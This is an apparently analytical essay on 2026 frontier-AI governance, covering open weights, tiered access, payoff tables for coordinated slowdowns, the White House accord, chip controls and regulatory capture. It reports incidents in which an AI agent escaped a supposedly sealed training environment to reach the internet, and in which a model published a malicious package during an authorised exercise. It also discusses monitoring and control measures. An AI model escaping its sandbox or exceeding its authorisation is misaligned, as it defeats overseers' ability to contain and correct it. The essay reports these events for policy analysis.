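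AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before open models offer similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model would match them by about November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The lag may depend on chip controls and on whether developers can train on their rivals' outputs.

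A few months is long enough to patch a known flaw in a widely used program, though many organisations take longer to install the patch. It is far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Restriction by one company therefore protects better against hacking than against biological weapons, even though the worst outcomes involve biology. In both cases, restriction only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

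### Access in tiers

Tiered access is meant to make the most of that time by giving capable models first to the people who need them for defence. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models in 2026, withholding the first one from the public. By November it was offering one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

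Toh and Jain want regulators or a standards body to run a similar system for all developers. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download it and use it anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** would serve researchers and businesses. Weaker models could have open weights, while stronger ones would require users to register and identify themselves.
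- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be available only to approved organisations, with records of how they used it, and nobody would publish the weights.

A regulator would give each model four ratings from 1 to 3, for its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a model rated 2, 3, 1 and 2 would go into the third tier. This would prevent a developer from getting a model with dangerous capabilities into a lower tier by describing it as educational.

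The rating for autonomy doesn't fit open weights well, though. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to tools and leave it running for days, so the regulator would have to judge what users could turn it into, not only what the developer released. The regulator would also need to set an absolute threshold for dangerous capabilities. If the top tier meant the best current models, each model would become eligible for open release once something better appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

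Tiers also control who uses a model but not how the model behaves. Mythos 5 published its malicious package during an exercise Anthropic had authorised, so checking the user's identity would not have prevented this. Approval also takes time. Hugging Face's staff had an open model available immediately when they needed to analyse the July attack, whereas applying for special access might have taken days.

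Toh and Jain concede that their system would concentrate power, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish weights regardless. Many governments also aren't ready to run the system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in several areas, including the governance of open-source AI.

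Still, tiered access is a sensible compromise for models with proven dangerous capabilities. It lets defenders use them while they are ahead, and it leaves weaker models open to the start-ups and hospitals that benefit from them. It works only as long as nobody publishes an equally capable model.

### Evidence that would change the balance

Repeating the laboratory trial with current open models would be especially useful, but the trial would need to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A result that ruled out any sizeable benefit would favour openness in biology, at least for models of that generation. A doubling would be a strong reason not to publish the weights of similar models unless developers could reliably leave out the dangerous knowledge.

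The *Deep Ignorance* approach could weaken the case that open weights add to the danger. If it worked in a frontier model and withstood well-funded attempts to undo it, developers could publish capable models with much less biological risk. They would not have that option if large models reconstructed the missing knowledge or lost too much useful science.

For hacking, records of real attacks would be more informative than benchmarks. If most criminals use hosted models through stolen or false accounts, keeping weights private would do little to stop them. The case for restriction would be stronger if investigators kept finding that attackers had used open models to do things they couldn't have done with older tools. A temporary restriction is also more useful the more flaws defenders can fix in the four to seven months they have.

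Until such evidence arrives, one reason for caution with the most capable models is that a developer can't take back weights once it has published them. If withholding them turns out to be a mistake, the developer can publish them six months later, and people can use existing open models in the meantime. This argument is strong for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, but weak for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

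## Whether restraint can be coordinated, and who would gain

Slowing development has the same weakness as withholding weights, but on a larger scale, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

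Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both prefer slowing down together to racing together. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They each get 1, though they would each have got 3 by slowing down together.

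### Penalties and inspectors

A government can change this by punishing developers that race. Suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability d and imposes a penalty of F. Racing is then worth 4 − dF if the rival slows down and 1 − dF if the rival races. In both cases, slowing down is better if dF is greater than 1. The regulator therefore has to catch more than half of offenders if the penalty is 2, and more than one in ten if it is 10.

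No authority can reliably punish the United States or China, so an agreement between them would depend on each side's ability to start racing again if the other cheats. Suppose they agree to slow down for a year, and treat the payoffs as monthly. A side that keeps the agreement earns 3 a month, or 36 over the year, if the other side keeps it too. A side that cheats from the start earns 4 a month until the other finds out, then 1 a month once both are racing. Cheating earns more than 36 only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. If inspectors discover it after one month, the cheating side earns 15.

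That calculation is too optimistic if AI systems can build better AI systems. A few months of secret work might then produce a lead that rivals could never close, which would be worth far more than 4 a month, so inspectors would have to detect cheating very quickly. The threat to resume racing also deters less towards the end of an agreement with a fixed end date, because little time is left for retaliation.

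The developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that really believes the race could kill everyone might not want to race alone, even if it could. If the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4, each developer's best choice is to do whatever the other does. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 1 + p, so A should slow down if p is above one half. Inspectors who could assure each developer that the other is slowing down would then be enough, without penalties. Whether penalties are needed therefore depends on whether the companies mean their warnings, and a regulator who can't tell should plan for penalties.

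When Anthropic proposed in June that the world should have the option of a pause, very little of what a pause would need existed. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed what was missing: a way for companies to confirm that their rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for when development is moving too fast, and a body with the authority to call a halt. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide the first. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

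### Companies that slowed down alone

According to the payoff table, a promise to slow down regardless of what rivals do won't last, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said* describes the old pledge as a promise never to train a model without safety guarantees. The new policy puts more weight on transparency, outside review and measures that the whole industry would need to take.

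OpenAI's behaviour fits the table less well. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

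Anthropic didn't follow. Days earlier, it had argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Meta was speeding up, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. OpenAI had slowed down first and alone, which is the worst of the four positions in the table.

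OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent training in a supposedly sealed environment had found a gap, reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The queries were harmless, but OpenAI was alarmingly slow to stop the run. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run failed to stop automatically, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI permanently abandoned that model's training.

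OpenAI set its own agents to look for similar gaps, and they found flaws in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

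OpenAI had reason to pause because a leaky test environment endangered the company itself. Another break-in might have brought lawsuits, angry customers and government action. This supports Zuckerberg's argument that companies have their own reasons to be careful, at least about harms that are visible and easy to trace to them. But each pause lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI resumed as soon as it had repaired the fault, so neither pause shows whether a company would give up its lead for a year because of a danger that might never appear.

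### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis promised

The three executives who backed Amodei in September made very different commitments. Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei thinks some useful agreements on pace would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. That month OpenAI also pledged to develop shared standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and to argue internationally for rules on when development should slow or stop.

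Musk and Hassabis both endorsed the essay, but neither promised to slow anything down. Musk, who counts Anthropic as a major customer of his data centres, said only, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and connected it to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body.

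Since then, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Musk's company, Google and four others have agreed to hire outside auditors. None of the three executives has accepted a common limit on how fast models may improve, the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the race. In their July petition, the employees asked Washington to help build the tools for such a limit in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

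### What Washington will and won't do

OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules and no single company should decide the pace, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The US government has since intervened forcefully in individual cases but refused to slow the industry as a whole.

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Axios' *Behind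 the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately concede that a hands-off approach is untenable.

The government has therefore shown that it can impose a heavy penalty quickly, but that doesn't solve the dilemma, because the penalty isn't tied to a known rule. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a company that slowed down couldn't tell whether officials would stop a rival that didn't.

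Having rejected a general slowdown in September, President Trump told Reuters in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. His main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, which he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

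- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with measures to prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

Trump called the US AI accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

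Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are the first deadlines. If the companies meet them, auditors will be able to check promises at every major American developer, which would have seemed unlikely in June. For now, though, the auditors will check whether safety controls work, and a company can pass no matter how fast it develops AI.

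Binding rules have come mostly from the states. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Transparency helps with verification but doesn't punish anyone for going too fast.

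### China, chips and copied models

Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The blogger Alberto quotes this passage and also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. A newspaper's attack isn't a formal negotiating position, and the US and Chinese governments cooperate a little. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

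The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing would see this as accepting limits on progress while its rival keeps the better chips. In the payoff table, slowing down together would be worth less to China than to the United States, and China might gain more by racing.

Even without an agreement, a country with a lead can slow down alone for a while, and chip controls extend that time. Suppose American companies lead by six months and halve their pace, while Chinese companies advance at the Americans' former pace. The lead disappears after a year. If a shortage of chips halves the Chinese pace too, the gap in capability stays the same.

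A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close a gap in the controls that let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them significant computing power this way. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would be close to the halving in the example, but it is one company's forecast, and Moonshot has reason to exaggerate. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three further bills on chips.

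The dispute over distillation affects the same calculation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such outputs independently. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Amodei had called for a crackdown in July (Willison, 2026).

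An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they rely on distillation to copy American models, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist. Distillation therefore partly supports slowing down, although people who fear China's progress often treat it as a reason not to. One American official told Reuters that copying was the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could slow down for longer than the race argument implies without losing its lead.

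The measures that make it safer to slow down alone also make an agreement harder to reach. Chip controls can give American companies a year or two, about as long as Amodei wants for alignment research. A much longer slowdown would need China's consent, and the controls would then be part of the negotiation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they regulate. LeCun accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed. Others see the warnings as a way to market the product to investors as immensely powerful before a stock-market listing. After Anthropic's June proposal, the software developer Manton Reece pointed out in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (Manton, 2026) that the company would keep bringing in billions in revenue during a pause while its competitors stood still.

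The companies do stand to gain from these warnings, which gives people a reason to discount claims that rest only on a company's word. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from saying something true. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests deserve more weight than a company's forecast of what its next model might do. Irving and Christiano, who now work outside the companies, are at least as worried as Amodei. The employees who signed the July petition are less independent than they may seem, since many presumably own shares.

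Amodei replies that he has asked for regulation for years, even when it brought accusations of hype and capture. Alberto finds him mostly honest, partly because he was asking long before he had the power to get it. Altman can point to his decision to delay taking OpenAI public, which looks like a sacrifice. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for the company to go public this year, given the concerns about safety. However, OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees that a listing might come in 2027 at the earliest, so the company may have given up little by waiting.

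It is more useful to ask what each rule would do to competition, whatever its supporters intend.

| Rule | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| The same fixed-cost audits for every developer | Large companies |
| Audits only above a threshold of computing power | Nobody much at first, then large companies if the threshold never rises |
| A wait before using a new model to build the next | Companies behind the leader |
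| A halt to all frontier training | Companies that already have the best models |
| An antitrust exemption for agreements on pace | Companies inside the agreement |
| Limits on open weights | Companies that sell access to closed models |
| A crackdown on distillation | Companies whose models others copy |

Audits favour large companies because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A $20 million review is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Monitoring like OpenAI's doesn't have this effect, because the computing it uses is proportional to the computing being monitored. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies far behind the frontier.

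The speed limit on self-improvement is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because it would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone. The antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion, because competitors allowed to agree to slow down together might also agree on what to sell and when. The exemption should therefore be narrow, and a public agency should supervise it. The accord carries a similar risk, because its signatories will meet to set standards and no start-up or developer specialising in open models was among them.

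Open weights are the hardest case. Amodei wants open and closed models to pass the same tests. That rule would not be neutral if passing required a developer to monitor users or withdraw the model later, because no open model could pass. It would then have the effect LeCun suspects, even if he is wrong about the motive.

### Racing while warning

Anthropic also faces the opposite accusation, that its warnings are true and it ignores them. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI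 to advance faster.

A developer can race while asking for a joint slowdown without being hypocritical. Under the incentives in the payoff table, a developer that would prefer mutual restraint but doesn't expect it will race. Those incentives don't settle whether a company ought to race, however, and a company that races also gives its rivals a stronger reason to do so.

Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI matched the offer of embedded evaluators within hours. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that this is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still far from adequate.

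Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that his strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than its rivals without abandoning that strategy. It has taken a small step in that direction by delaying its next training run to January, without a promise from anyone else to wait.
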